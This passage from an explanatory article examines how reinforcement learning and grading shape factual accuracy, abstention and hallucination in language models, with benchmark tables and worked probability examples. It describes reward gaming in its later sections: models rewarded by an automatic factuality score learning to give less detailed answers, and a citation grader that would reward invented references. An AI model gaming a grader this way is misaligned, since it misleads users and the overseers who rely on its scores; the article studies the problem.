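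|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The safeguard cut errors for every model, but it also cut accuracy, so a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it.

Instructions had a large effect too. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to make its best guess and that only correct answers earned credit. Its weights were unchanged, so the nine-point gain required no new facts. When the prompt instead offered half credit for abstaining, GPT-5's score for correct answers minus false ones rose from 5 points to 18. The models could evidently distinguish some of their likely errors from their likely successes, even if they didn't do so by default. With heavier penalties for errors,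 though, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better never to answer.

Some developers now report more than accuracy. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a net score, which subtracts false answers from correct ones. But neither a net score nor a comparison between finished models can isolate the effect of RL, because developers also change the pretraining data, the SFT data and the instructions on when to abstain. To isolate it, a developer would have to publish the shares of correct answers, false answers and abstentions for the same model immediately before and after RL.

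### When the grader is wrong

The problems so far come from what the reward favors, but the grader can also misjudge answers. If it is too strict, the model can learn to stop answering. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model-based grader with fixed rules, the model trained with the three-way reward abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong, even with documents in its prompt. This is probably because the rules rejected correct answers in unexpected wordings. If a model is right 80% of the time but the grader accepts only 60% of its correct answers, an attempt is marked correct 48% of the time, and abstaining gives a higher average reward.

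A grader that accepts false answers is more dangerous, because RL can then strengthen a falsehood by the same mechanism that recovers a suppressed truth. Suppose the answer key wrongly gives Hamburg as Brandhorst's birthplace. In the original example, Hamburg has a probability of 50%, so its average push is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Lübeck, the true answer, gets only 0.09 with a correct key. Hamburg gets nearly three times the push because the model already says it more often. Even Bremen, a less popular falsehood, would get a push of 0.16 if the key named it.

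If the grader accepts both Hamburg and Lübeck, RL makes both answers more probable. In Li and Liu's ideal case, the two probabilities grow by the same factor, so Hamburg stays five times as probable as Lübeck. The reward could approach its maximum while the greedy answer, Hamburg, remained wrong.

Occasional grading mistakes do less harm. Suppose the grader always accepts Lübeck and accepts Hamburg by mistake 30% of the time. The average reward starts at 0.25, so both answers initially gain probability, with pushes of 0.075 for Lübeck and 0.025 for Hamburg. Once the average reward passes 0.3, Hamburg starts to lose probability. The long-run result depends on whether the grader accepts the truth more often than any falsehood, but a short training run might stop before Hamburg's probability has fallen.

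There is little direct evidence from factual questions. Hou and colleagues trained on falsified encyclopedia articles, in effect using a wrong answer key. But their plain GRPO version had probably already learned some of the falsehoods through supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

Spurious rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's mathematics scores, but this is weak evidence that they would be harmless in training on factual questions. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still contain useful steps for the reward to strengthen, while a one-word false answer has no such steps.

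Yang and colleagues' grader probably did little damage of this kind, since in their check it accepted no answer that the human annotators rejected. But short answers with a reference to compare against are relatively easy to grade. According to *Nature*'s paper on hallucinations, model-based graders sometimes accept long, incorrect responses, even in mathematics.

Longer answers also give a model more ways to satisfy a grader without being more informative. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that models rewarded with an automatic factuality score learned to give less detailed or less relevant answers. A response with one safe statement can score higher than a useful one with nine true statements and one false one. A model trained with added rewards for detail and relevance had a rate of false statements 23.1 points lower on average, and its answers were 23% more detailed.

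Some graders might even reward falsehoods. Naboulsi trained one to judge responses only by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. The grader rated the output of further-trained models above that of the original models 86% of the time, mainly because the further-trained models' output contained more citations. Naboulsi didn't use this grader to train a model, but a model trained with it would get as much reward for an invented reference as for a real one.
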